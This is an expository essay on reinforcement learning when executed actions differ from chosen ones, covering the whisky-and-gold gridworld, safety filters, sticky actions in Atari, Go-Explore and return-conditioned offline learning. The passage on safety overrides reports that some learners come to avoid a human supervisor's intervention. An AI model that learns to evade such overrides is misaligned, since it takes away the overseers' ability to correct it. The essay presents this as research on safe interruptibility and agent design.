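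When the action carried out can differ from the one chosen, in a way that depends on the choice, the best choice may stay the same or reverse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so a learner that records its choices picks right. A learner that records where the mouse went values right at 0.9 and left at 0.1, so it also picks right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, choosing right gets the cheese 30% of the time and choosing left 70%, so the mouse should choose left in order to slip right. The learner that records movements still values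 right at 0.9 and left at 0.1, so it keeps choosing right.

Shani and colleagues also tested the records on video games and simulated robots. Their baselines were standard deep learning methods, which store the applied action and ignore future exploration. One variant kept this record but allowed for future exploration in the target. The other stored the chosen action, which takes only a small change to the program. These are some of the scores after training, with exploration nearly or entirely switched off:

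| Task | Applied action, standard target | Applied action, target allows for exploration | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 9,049 | 9,491 | 12,846 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 | 1,638 | 2,686 |
| Qbert | 15,627 | 15,780 | 16,082 |
| Breakout | 402 | 390 | 392 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,729 | 3,147 | 4,579 |
| Hopper (robot) | 3,099 | 3,071 | 3,037 |

Storing the chosen action gave a higher average than the baseline in four of the five games and five of the six robot tasks, though some of the differences were small. In theory, the two variants have the same best policy on the games, so the large gap between them on Riverraid must come from how well the networks learned, and the formula can't predict it.

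Shani and colleagues prove that a policy trained to cope with ε-greedy exploration never does worse when the exploration rate is lower than in training. There is no such guarantee for the Gaussian noise in the robot tasks. A policy trained for ε-greedy exploration may still do worse than the best policy for an agent that doesn't explore. They bound the loss from planning for exploration, and from exploring, at εL/(1 − γ), where L is the most the agent can lose by making one random move and then acting perfectly. With their settings for the games, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound equals L, so the loss could be as large as that from one worst-case mistake.

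This caution can go too far in a version of cliff walking where a narrow passage joins two halves of the grid. The agent explores 30% of the time, and with that much exploration, the best policy is to stay in the starting half and never try for the goal. Reducing exploration to 10% around the passage improved the results of learners that accounted for exploration, but not those of ordinary Q-learning.

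### Whisky and gold

The rate of random moves was fixed in the cliff task, but in an experiment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) it depends on what the agent does. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a piece of gold, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each move reduces the total reward by 1. During training, 20% of the agent's actions are random before it drinks any whisky. If it walks over a flask of whisky on the way, it gains 5, but from then on 90% of its actions are random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it doesn't have to guess why its moves have become unreliable.

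Rainbow is a deep learning program that combines several improvements to Q-learning. When trained with its usual Q-learning update, it drank the whisky and got a lower return. When trained with a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

The Q-learning target for the step onto the whisky is the reward of 5 for drinking, minus 1 for the move, plus the value of walking straight to the gold. A drunk agent rarely walks straight, but the learner records each stumble as a move in the direction the agent stumbled, so stumbling doesn't lower the value of the right direction. Observing that the agent is drunk makes no difference either, because Q-learning estimates that a drunk agent is as close to the gold as a sober one. Sarsa's targets include the stumbles, so the low values propagate back to the decision to drink.

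Rainbow normally uses three-step returns, which Leike and colleagues switched off for these experiments. The target is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · max_b Q(s₃,b)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the next three rewards and s₃ is the state that the agent reaches after three steps. The agent still assumes perfect actions from s₃ onwards, but the second and third steps are ones that it took, stumbles included.

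If a random action is equally likely to be any of the four, a drunk agent that chooses to go right does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and goes left with probability 0.225. Away from the walls, it advances by only 0.1 squares per move on average. A three-step target contains one step in the recorded direction and two drunken steps, so when the recorded step is to the right, the agent advances 1.2 squares on average in three moves. Q-learning with one-step targets values actions as if the agent advanced 3. The researchers reported that with three-step returns the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. They called this "partial on-policy behavior" and used one-step returns to keep the comparison with Sarsa clear.

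The paper's explanation for the main result is that off-policy methods learn the best policy as if the agent could follow it, while on-policy methods adapt to the agent's deficiencies. This fits both versions of Rainbow, but it doesn't hold for learners in general.

### The policy as given and as executed

Langlois and Everitt analysed the same problem with their modified-action MDP, in which the probability of the realised action can depend on the agent's entire policy. They distinguish the virtual policy, π, which the learner specifies, from the empirical policy, which gives the probabilities of the actions the agent executes after any alteration. If the virtual policy is always to go right and a fault sends the agent left one time in ten, the empirical policy is 90% right and 10% left.

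The agent chooses its action before it knows whether that action will be altered. To make this clear, Kenton and colleagues redrew the model with separate variables for the decision and the possibly altered action. The learner finds out afterwards, when it sees which action the agent carried out. The learners below that keep Q-values record this realised action.

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy Bellman's equation, written here for Q-values:

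Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · max_b Q(s′,b)

The alteration doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. Its solution is the same as in an environment where every command works, and Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to it if the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state. (Random exploration may not be enough for that, since an alteration can block some actions altogether.)

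Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the next action, but "next action" is ambiguous when the action carried out can differ from the one chosen. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's policy, even if the agent then carries out a different one. Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. The two methods are the same when nothing alters the agent's actions.

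As its exploration fades, virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, because neither algorithm's equation includes the alteration of actions. Empirical Sarsa's values account for how often later actions are altered, but it still chooses the current action by comparing the values of realised actions, as if the chosen action were certain to be carried out.

Evolution strategies instead try out many slightly different policies, measure the total return of each, and move towards the ones that did best. They don't need to credit individual actions, and the measured return includes the effects of every alteration to those actions. But they learn much more slowly because they ignore the structure of the problem.

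Adding a step to the opening example shows how these learners differ. The agent can now take a guaranteed reward of 3 and stop, or go on to choose between A and B. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent has stopped exploring.

- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value going on at 10, because they expect to choose A and have it work. They go on, choose A and earn 0 on average.
- Empirical Sarsa would also choose A, but it knows from experience that half of those choices turn into C. It values going on at 0 and takes the 3.
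- An evolution strategy can find the best policy, which is to go on and choose B for a return of 6.

| Learner | On-policy or off-policy | Accounts for alteration of the current action | Accounts for alteration of later actions | Average return in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | No | 0 |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | No | 0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes | 3 |
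| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The three on-policy learners behave in three different ways, and one of them matches Q-learning. A designer therefore can't tell whether a learner will account for alterations just from knowing that it is on-policy. That depends on whether the equation the learner is designed to solve includes the alteration.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on a smaller whisky-and-gold grid, four squares wide and two high. They biased the agent's moves after drinking away from the gold, because random moves do less harm on such a small grid. After drinking, an agent that chooses to go right does so only 19% of the time and goes left 36%. In every training run, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to head for the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it.

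Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, although the version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update had not done so in the 2017 experiment. In 2017 the whisky raised the agent's exploration rate, so the resulting random moves were part of the policy from which Sarsa took its next action. Langlois and Everitt moved the randomness outside the policy, where virtual Sarsa does not take it into account. Both designs affect the agent's movements in the same way and differ only in where the program adds the randomness.

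Whisky affects only later steps, so this test can't separate empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy, but another of their experiments does. An agent makes a single choice among three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment executes each option with a probability proportional to exp(−3π), where π is the option's probability under the policy, so it favours the options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the option worth 1. The environment then almost always executed one of the other two, for an average return of −0.46. The evolution strategy gave the worst option a probability of 0.65 and the best one only 0.02, for an average return of 0.55.

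They also ran REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, on this last task. REINFORCE split its choices between the options worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, less than any of the other four learners. The researchers can show that it behaves differently from the others, but they left a precise account of its behaviour for later work.

### When no policy satisfies the empirical objective

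Empirical Sarsa has a further problem, which is that its equations may have no solution. Its values depend on how the environment alters the policy, and the policy in turn depends on the values. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount of 0.9:

- Action 1 pays 2 and ends the episode.
- Action 2 costs 2 and ends the episode.
- Action 3 pays 1 and lets the agent choose again.

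The environment carries out every action as commanded unless the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, in which case the environment carries out action 2.

Action 2 is never attractive, so suppose the policy chooses action 3 with probability p and action 1 otherwise. As long as p is below 1, nothing alters the agent's actions, and the value of action 3 satisfies

Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 · [(1 − p) · 2 + p · Q(3)]

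which gives Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8p)/(1 − 0.9p). This is 2.8 at p = 0, about 3.5 at p = 0.5, and nearly 10 when p is close to 1. It is always higher than the 2 for action 1, so a policy that takes the most valuable action should always choose action 3.

But once the policy does that, the environment substitutes action 2 on the next step. The value of action 3 drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 becomes the best choice. If the policy switches to action 1, then p is 0, and action 3 looks better again. No policy agrees with its own values, and the proof that empirical Sarsa converges doesn't apply. (The printed proof has two small slips in its arithmetic, but its conclusion is correct.)

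Maximising the return directly is less of a problem. A policy that chooses action 3 with probability 0.99 has an expected return of about 9.3, and one that chooses it with probability 0.999 has about 9.9. There is no best policy, because the return drops to −2 at a probability of 1, but an evolution strategy could get close to 10.

### Choosing what to record

Q-learning ignores an alteration if the record contains the realised action, but a designer can make it account for the alteration, without changing the algorithm, by recording the intended action instead. The alteration then becomes part of the transition probabilities, as with the faulty junction, whose steering could be treated as part of the environment. In the whisky experiment, when a drunk agent chose to go right, Q-learning would attribute the resulting stumbles in every direction to that choice. The value of being drunk would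 fall, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask. The designer has this choice only for alterations that can be treated as part of the environment, which excludes the supervisor that first tests the agent's policy in a simulation.

Ignoring an alteration to the agent's chosen action is harmful if the agent's own behaviour causes the alteration and the effect will last. A robot that damages its motors by moving too fast should learn that the damage makes its later actions less reliable. If it assumes that its actions will be carried out perfectly from the next step onwards, it has no reason to slow down.

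If a safety override will be removed after training, the learner should record the action carried out rather than the one it chose. Suppose a human supervisor takes the wheel whenever a self-driving car in training is about to leave the road. If the record contains the car's own command, steering towards the verge appears harmless, because the car ended up safely back in its lane each time. The car may come to rely on a correction that will disappear. If the record contains the supervisor's steering, the good result counts in favour of steering back into the lane, and Q-learning learns to drive without help. In experiments where a supervisor could override an agent's actions, Q-learning did not learn to avoid the override, while learners that took account of the override generally learned to avoid it.

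A learner can't handle both overrides and self-damage correctly if it records all alterations to its actions in the same way. Q-learning with realised actions correctly ignores overrides, but it also ignores self-damage. Empirical Sarsa avoids self-damage, but it also responds to overrides. The designer therefore has to decide separately how to record each alteration.

A single record can sometimes let the learner account for one source of deviation and ignore another. Suppose a supervisor may change the agent's command before it reaches a worn motor, which then carries it out imperfectly. If the learner records the command the motor receives, Q-learning will account for the wear and ignore the supervisor's changes.

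The choice can also require changing the program. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow so that it learned from the executed action whenever something outside the agent had replaced the action it chose. Without that change, Rainbow would have treated the replacement as part of the environment, and the theory that predicted its behaviour would not have applied.

Safety filters for robots raise the question differently because they often stay in place after training. A common type replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns about its unfiltered commands. The other makes the filter the last stage of the policy, so the robot always carries out the action the policy produces.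 The paper proves that the best achievable values are the same for both under mild assumptions.

Learning is harder than that result suggests, because many commands can lead to the same movement. If a filter limits a robot's speed to 1 metre per second, commands for 1.2, 3 and 10 metres per second all produce a speed of 1 and earn the same reward. If the best speed is 0.8 and the policy outputs 3, a slightly lower command earns the same reward, so the reward gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the command.

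When the filter is part of the policy, this problem enters the calculation directly, because the learner works out how a small change in the command would affect the movement and gets zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the learner relies on an estimate of each command's value, which only approximates the flat region where changing the command doesn't change the movement. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, the problem did more damage when the filter was part of the policy.

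A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the size of the filter's correction. A command of 3 metres per second then receives a larger penalty than a command of 1.2, which pushes the policy towards the safe range. The penalty need not lower the best possible return, since the agent can always command the safe action itself and avoid the correction. With suitable remedies of this kind, policies with a built-in filter matched or outperformed those that treated the filter as part of the environment on a range of tasks.

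## Memorised action sequences in deterministic simulators

Whether to record the intended or the realised action matters only when the two can differ. In many simulators they never do, and nothing else is random either. The same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by finding one good sequence of actions and replaying it, regardless of what is on the screen.

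An agent under open-loop control follows a fixed sequence of actions, whereas one under closed-loop control chooses each action from the latest observation. If a simulator is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the best fixed sequence scores as high as the best closed-loop policy, because the starting state and past actions determine every observation. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent has memorised a sequence or learned to respond to observations.

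### One slip in a script

Frozen Lake is deterministic when slipping is turned off, so the script "down, down, right, down, right, right" takes the agent from the start to the goal every time.

If exactly one of the six moves slips sideways, the agent fails to reach the goal. If the first move slides the agent right into cell 1, the next command, down, takes it into the hole at cell 5. If the first move slides it left, it hits the wall and stays put. It is then one square behind the script, so the third command, right, takes it from cell 4 into the same hole. Of the twelve possible single slips, two for each move, six end in a hole and six leave the agent short of the goal when the script ends.

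The shortest-path policy from the dry lake makes the same six moves when the agent doesn't slip, but it chooses each one based on the agent's current cell. It still reaches the goal after ten of the twelve slips. The other two drop the agent into a hole, and no policy can recover from that.

Long scripts are even more fragile. With a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step, a 500-step script runs undisturbed with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Half of all attempts are disturbed within the first 69 steps. The disturbance rate would have to be below about 0.14% per step for the script to have an even chance of finishing undisturbed.

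### Atari without a human player

Much of the research on this problem uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which lets programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The console had no outside source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that the games instead used a number generator with a fixed starting value and advanced it on every frame, including during the title screen. Each game was different because people took varying amounts of time to start playing. A program, however, can start on the same frame every time, in which case the enemies in River Raid always make the same moves.

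Other games used the player's own actions as a source of randomness. This makes mistakes more disruptive to a memorised script, because a mistimed button press that does no immediate damage may still change what the enemies do later.

### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute, designed to exploit this determinism. It stores everything that has happened in a tree. Each node is a complete history, meaning all the actions and observations since the start of the game, and each branch is an action tried from there. The algorithm repeats four steps:

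1. Start a new game at the root of the tree.
2. At each node, usually take the action with the highest stored value. Occasionally take a random action, and do so less often at nodes that the agent has visited many times.
3. When the game ends, add any new nodes and the rewards received.
4. Work backwards from the last step to the root, updating the value of each action on the path.

In a deterministic game, the update in step 4 is

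Q̂(h,a) = r + γ · max_b Q̂(h′,b)

where h is the history before the action, h′ is the history after it, and r is the reward. The Brute uses γ = 1 and gives untried actions a value of −∞. This is Bellman's equation applied to the part of the tree that the agent has seen.

Suppose all the points come at the end of a game and the first game scores 300. The second game follows the same path until a random action at step 40, then scores 500. The update raises the stored value to 500 at every node from step 40 back to the root, and the third game follows the new path. If the second game had scored 100, the best stored value before step 40 would have stayed at 300, and the agent would have returned to the old path. One try of each action is enough because each stored value is a score the agent has already achieved and can get again by replaying the same actions.

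Randomness removes this guarantee. A single lucky result can make an action look better than it is, and averaging over many tries is difficult because the same history rarely recurs. If a quarter of command changes took effect late, a history with 20 changes, all on time, would recur in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of attempts. Each late command that shows on the screen leads to a new node with nothing stored beneath it.

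Machado and colleagues tested the Brute on five games with and without sticky actions, which repeat the previously executed action with a fixed probability, here 25%. They compared it with two learners that generalise between similar screens. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network that reads the screen. The other is a version of Sarsa with hand-designed image features. Each learner played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over its last 100 games:

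| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, no noise | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

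Without noise, the Brute had the best score on Asterix and Space Invaders, about twice DQN's on each. Sticky actions cut its scores by 96% and 90%. DQN's largest drop was 11%, on Asterix, and Sarsa lost at most 19% on any game.

The Brute played all 50 million frames of the second test with sticky actions, so its failure did not come from replaying a finished script under new conditions. It learned poorly in the noisy game, even though its tree allows for random results, because its method of learning depends on seeing the same history again.

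Memorising action sequences isn't always the best strategy, even in a deterministic game. The Brute lost to both learners on three of the five games, and it hardly scored on Freeway. But Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### How sticky actions work

At each frame t, the agent commands aₜ and the simulator executes

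ãₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, or ãₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where ς is the stickiness. The repeated action is the one the simulator last executed, which may not be the one the agent last commanded.

The result of a command therefore depends on the last realised action, so the state must include that action, as it did for the junction with repeating steering.

An agent that knows only its own commands can usually infer the last realised action, because it is almost always the same as the agent's last command. Agents playing Atari games commonly hold each command for four or five frames. If the simulator repeats the previous realised action with probability ς = 0.25 on each frame, the chance that a new command has still not taken effect after five frames is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

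The delay before a new command takes effect is k frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) At ς = 25%, three quarters of new commands take effect immediately and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. The ALE's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, gives 25% as the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag. This small random delay is enough to make the Brute perform badly because a script cannot correct for it.

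### Other ways to add noise

Researchers had already tried several ways of making Atari games less predictable. Machado and colleagues compare these with sticky actions:

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start | The game is deterministic afterwards |
| Random starts | The game starts from a position taken from a person's play | The game is deterministic afterwards, and scores from different positions aren't comparable |
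| Uniform action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | It can force a move that the agent would never make |
| Random frame skips | Each command lasts for a random number of frames | The agent can't react until the command ends |

With up to 30 no-ops, a game can begin in at most 31 ways. An agent can memorise an action sequence for each, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well. On Freeway, the no-ops have no effect.

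The difference between the noise rules is clearest in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. An agent about to land on an edge cube may still be holding the direction that brought it there. With sticky actions, if it commands "stay still" three frames before landing, the old direction will still be active when it lands only 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time. Once "stay still" has taken effect, the agent is safe for as long as it keeps giving that command, because the only action that can be repeated is "stay still".

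Under uniform action noise, standing still does not keep the agent safe, because each random replacement may make it hop off the edge, however long it has been still. With random delays, the agent keeps moving in its old direction until the delay ends, even if it changed its command in time. Both rules hurt the performance of careful players as well as memorised scripts, whereas sticky actions mostly affect the scripts.

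Hausknecht and Stone had measured this difference two years earlier. They evolved two agents with NEAT, a method that improves neural networks by keeping and varying the best ones. One agent evolved in deterministic games. The other evolved in the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step, and it scored lower than the first when there was no noise. They then ran both agents on 61 games under three kinds of disturbance, looking for one that would hurt only the first agent, which had memorised action sequences.

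- Up to 499 no-ops at the start changed the memoriser's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But they also badly hurt the agent that had evolved with noise.
- Random actions sharply reduced the memoriser's scores even at a rate of 0.5%.
- Randomly repeated actions did as much damage to the memoriser and had very little effect on the other agent.

Each setting was run only once through the 61 games, so the results are better evidence about the overall pattern than about any one game. They also can't show how much noise an agent should train with, because they include only one agent trained with noise.

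### Go-Explore

An algorithm can also use determinism to find a solution and add noise afterwards. Go-Explore, developed at Uber's AI laboratory, did this on two games that most learners had played badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. In Pitfall, treasures are rare and many actions lose points, so most learners find it safest to stand still.

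Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, along with the best sequence of actions that led to each one. To decide whether two moments in a game count as the same place, its simplest version shrinks the screen to a tiny grey image and compares the results. The algorithm picks a place from the archive, returns to it, takes 100 random actions, and stores anything new or better that it finds. (Each random action has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, so that the agent keeps going in one direction for a while.)

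Returning to an earlier point in the game is easy in a simulator, because the program can save the game's complete state and load it later. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that loading saved states solved the game's first level 45 times faster than replaying the actions from the start. An agent that loads a saved state doesn't have to repeat a difficult jump to explore what lies beyond it.

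This exploration produces a fragile script of memorised actions. A second phase, called robustification, uses the script as a demonstration to train a neural network. The network starts near the end of the demonstration and practises with noise until it does about as well as the script. The starting point then moves back a little at a time until the network can play from the beginning. Unlike the script, the trained network chooses its actions based on what is on the screen.

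### Whether the result counts

The November 2018 announcement of Go-Explore reported average scores of 469,209 on Montezuma's Revenge and over 21,000 on Pitfall, up from previous bests of 11,347 and zero respectively. These versions of Go-Explore defined places by facts about the game, such as the room and the player's position. Without such facts, the average on Montezuma's Revenge was 35,410.

The objection came quickly. The robustification phase and the tests had used random no-ops, but by then Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions as the standard. Lehman and colleagues first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the robustification phase:

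| Game and version | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, game facts | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen only | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Pitfall, game facts | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

(The update gives 72,543 for the version without game facts and 19,540 for the one with them, but the order is almost certainly reversed, since the screen-only network had averaged just 35,410 under easier conditions.)

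All the networks could cope with a random start, but sticky actions reduced their scores by 45% to 85%. Training with the right noise recovered nearly all of the loss in two cases and about half in the third. The final networks play well in a game that stays noisy throughout, which settles the complaint about testing.

The complaint about Go-Explore's training remains, because other methods had to explore with sticky actions switched on and without loading saved states. Lehman and colleagues reply that a robot's designers want a reliable robot and needn't care whether its training began in a deterministic simulator. They accept that some agents have to learn in the real world, where nobody can reload a saved state, and they propose separate benchmarks for the two cases. Separate benchmarks seem to me the right way to report results, but they also mean that the 2018 scores were not evidence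 that Go-Explore could explore a noisy world.

Finding the route first can also produce the wrong route, because a search without noise would choose the short path beside the cliff even if slips were common enough to make the detour better. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that some lucky sequences can't be repeated reliably in a noisy environment, even by an agent that acts perfectly, but reports that this was not a major obstacle in its experiments. On eleven difficult games, all tested with sticky actions, the robustified networks beat the scripts on seven, tied on one and did worse on three. The largest loss was on Gravitar, where the scripts scored 13,385 and the networks 7,588. The networks could beat the scripts because the second phase kept improving the score and learned from ten demonstrations at once.

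The same paper also tests a version that trains a network to travel back to places in the archive instead of loading saved states, so it has to deal with randomness throughout training. Using game-specific knowledge, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, while the version that loads saved states averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. The trained network still beats the earlier records by a wide margin, so exploring under noise works, but its scores are roughly 18 and 5 times lower. Some of that gap might close with more training, since the scores were still rising when the runs ended.

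By this time Ecoffet and colleagues had adopted the stricter standard themselves, and they excluded rival results tested only with no-ops from their comparison.

### Current defaults

The ALE has used 25% sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0, but the ready-made environments built on it differ. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the versions whose names end in "v5" use 25%, while those ending in "NoFrameskip-v4", which the page calls "the most popular environment", use none. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, which covers running many games at once, also shows a default of zero. EnvPool, a fast simulation library, and Hugging Face's *Atari Environment*, part of the newer OpenEnv framework, show the same default.

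*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a research library from Google, turned sticky actions on by default, although the published settings for all four of its learners had left them off. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in the games compared. Rankings were less stable when several settings changed together. On Seaquest, C51, a descendant of DQN, led under the published settings, but another descendant, IQN, led under Dopamine's defaults.

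So many defaults are zero that some papers from 2025 and 2026 probably still report deterministic results, though the defaults don't show how many. When a paper doesn't give the repeat probability, the environment's name can indicate it. The default is 25% for "ALE/Breakout-v5" and zero for "BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4", but the researchers may have changed the setting.

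## Learners that misjudge the part played by chance

The Brute did badly under sticky actions partly because it treated a lucky score as repeatable. Neural networks can make similar mistakes, even though they generalise far better. A network may learn to copy actions that succeeded by luck, or a planner may rely on a learned model that omits many possible outcomes. A reward for exploring can also keep an agent in front of a source of random noise.

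### Copying lucky gambles

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded episodes, without letting it try anything new. One popular approach treats this as a prediction problem. Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same kind of neural network as language models to predict the recorded action from the state, the history so far and the return that followed. After training, the user sets a high target return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. The method never estimates how good an action is on average.

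Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a one-choice game to show the problem. The agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, or one of two gambles. The first gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, which averages −2.5. The second never gives exactly 1. The recorded episodes contain all three actions equally often.

With a target of 1, the network imitates the episodes that returned 1. How often it picks each action follows from Bayes' rule:

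P(a | return = 1) ∝ μ(a) · P(return = 1 | a)

where μ(a) is the action's share of the recorded data. For the safe action the product is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and for the first gamble it is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The agent therefore plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, for an average return of

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data doesn't help, because it only makes the network's estimates of these proportions more accurate. A target of 1 still leaves out every episode in which the gamble lost.

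The result also depends on the policy that collected the data. If that policy had taken this gamble in 90% of the recorded episodes and the safe action in 5%, the agent would gamble 90% of the time and average −2.15.

Copying the actions that led to success works in a deterministic environment, and most of the standard tests for offline learning, including simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Paster and colleagues argue that these tests have therefore hidden the weakness of copying when outcomes depend partly on chance.

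### When a target is safe

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when an agent of this kind will reliably achieve a target outcome z, given unlimited data:

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

In words, once we know the starting state and the actions, learning that the episode ended in z must tell us nothing more about how the environment responded. The gamble fails this test. It wins half the time, but among episodes that returned 1 it always won. The outcome "the agent chose the safe action" passes, because it depends only on the agent. (The theorem needs a policy that takes the whole history into account. An earlier draft left this out, and another research group found a counterexample.)

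Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each episode with an average over similar episodes. It works in three stages:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network tries to predict the agent's actions from the cluster label, and a third tries to predict the environment's next state. Training adjusts the labels to help the second network and hinder the third.
2. ESPER calculates the average return in each cluster.
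3. A policy learns to predict actions as before, but from the cluster's average return instead of the return of the single episode.

If the label recorded whether the gamble had won, the third network could use it to predict the result, so training would remove that information from the label. Giving every episode the same label would also stop the third network from using it to predict the result, but the second network would then learn nothing about the agent's choices. In the gambling game, each ideal cluster contains one action. The gamble's cluster averages −2.5 and the safe action's averages 1, so a target of 1 now selects only the safe action.

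The other two tests are larger. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the recorded episodes come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on the opponent not to block. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears at random after every move. Paster and colleagues shortened the game so that it ends with a reward of 1 when the player makes a 128 tile.

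They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline relative of Q-learning that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. These are the best average returns over three training runs, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

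The Connect Four score reported for Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's text gives a limit of 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scores highest whichever number is right, but the ranking of the two baselines depends on the correct number.

CQL solves the gambling game because Q-learning averages over the outcomes of each action, including losses. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million steps made no difference to Decision Transformer's results but brought ESPER's closer to their targets.

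ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail in environments that are too hard to predict. It also trains networks against each other, a process that is sensitive to the training settings and can produce different clusters in different runs.

### Almost deterministic environments

It would be convenient if a little randomness did only a little harm. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that this isn't generally true. Their guarantee has three conditions:

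- At every step, the environment departs from a fixed response with probability at most ε.
- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes achieves exactly the target return.
- The target goes down by each reward as the agent receives it.

If an episode has H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

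With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the formula gives a limit of 120, which is more than the highest possible return, so it provides no guarantee.

The 1/α matters because high targets are rarely reached in the data. Suppose that a steady option always pays 0.99, a long shot pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the data contains each equally often. With a target of 1, the agent always takes the long shot and averages 0.01, whereas choosing at random would average 0.5.

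A target of 0.99 fixes that case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also describe one where no target works. A good option pays 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.01, but the good option appears in only 1% of the recorded episodes. Successes from the two are equally common (0.01 × 0.99 each), so an agent given a target of 1 picks each option half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, and an agent given that target almost always picks the bad option.

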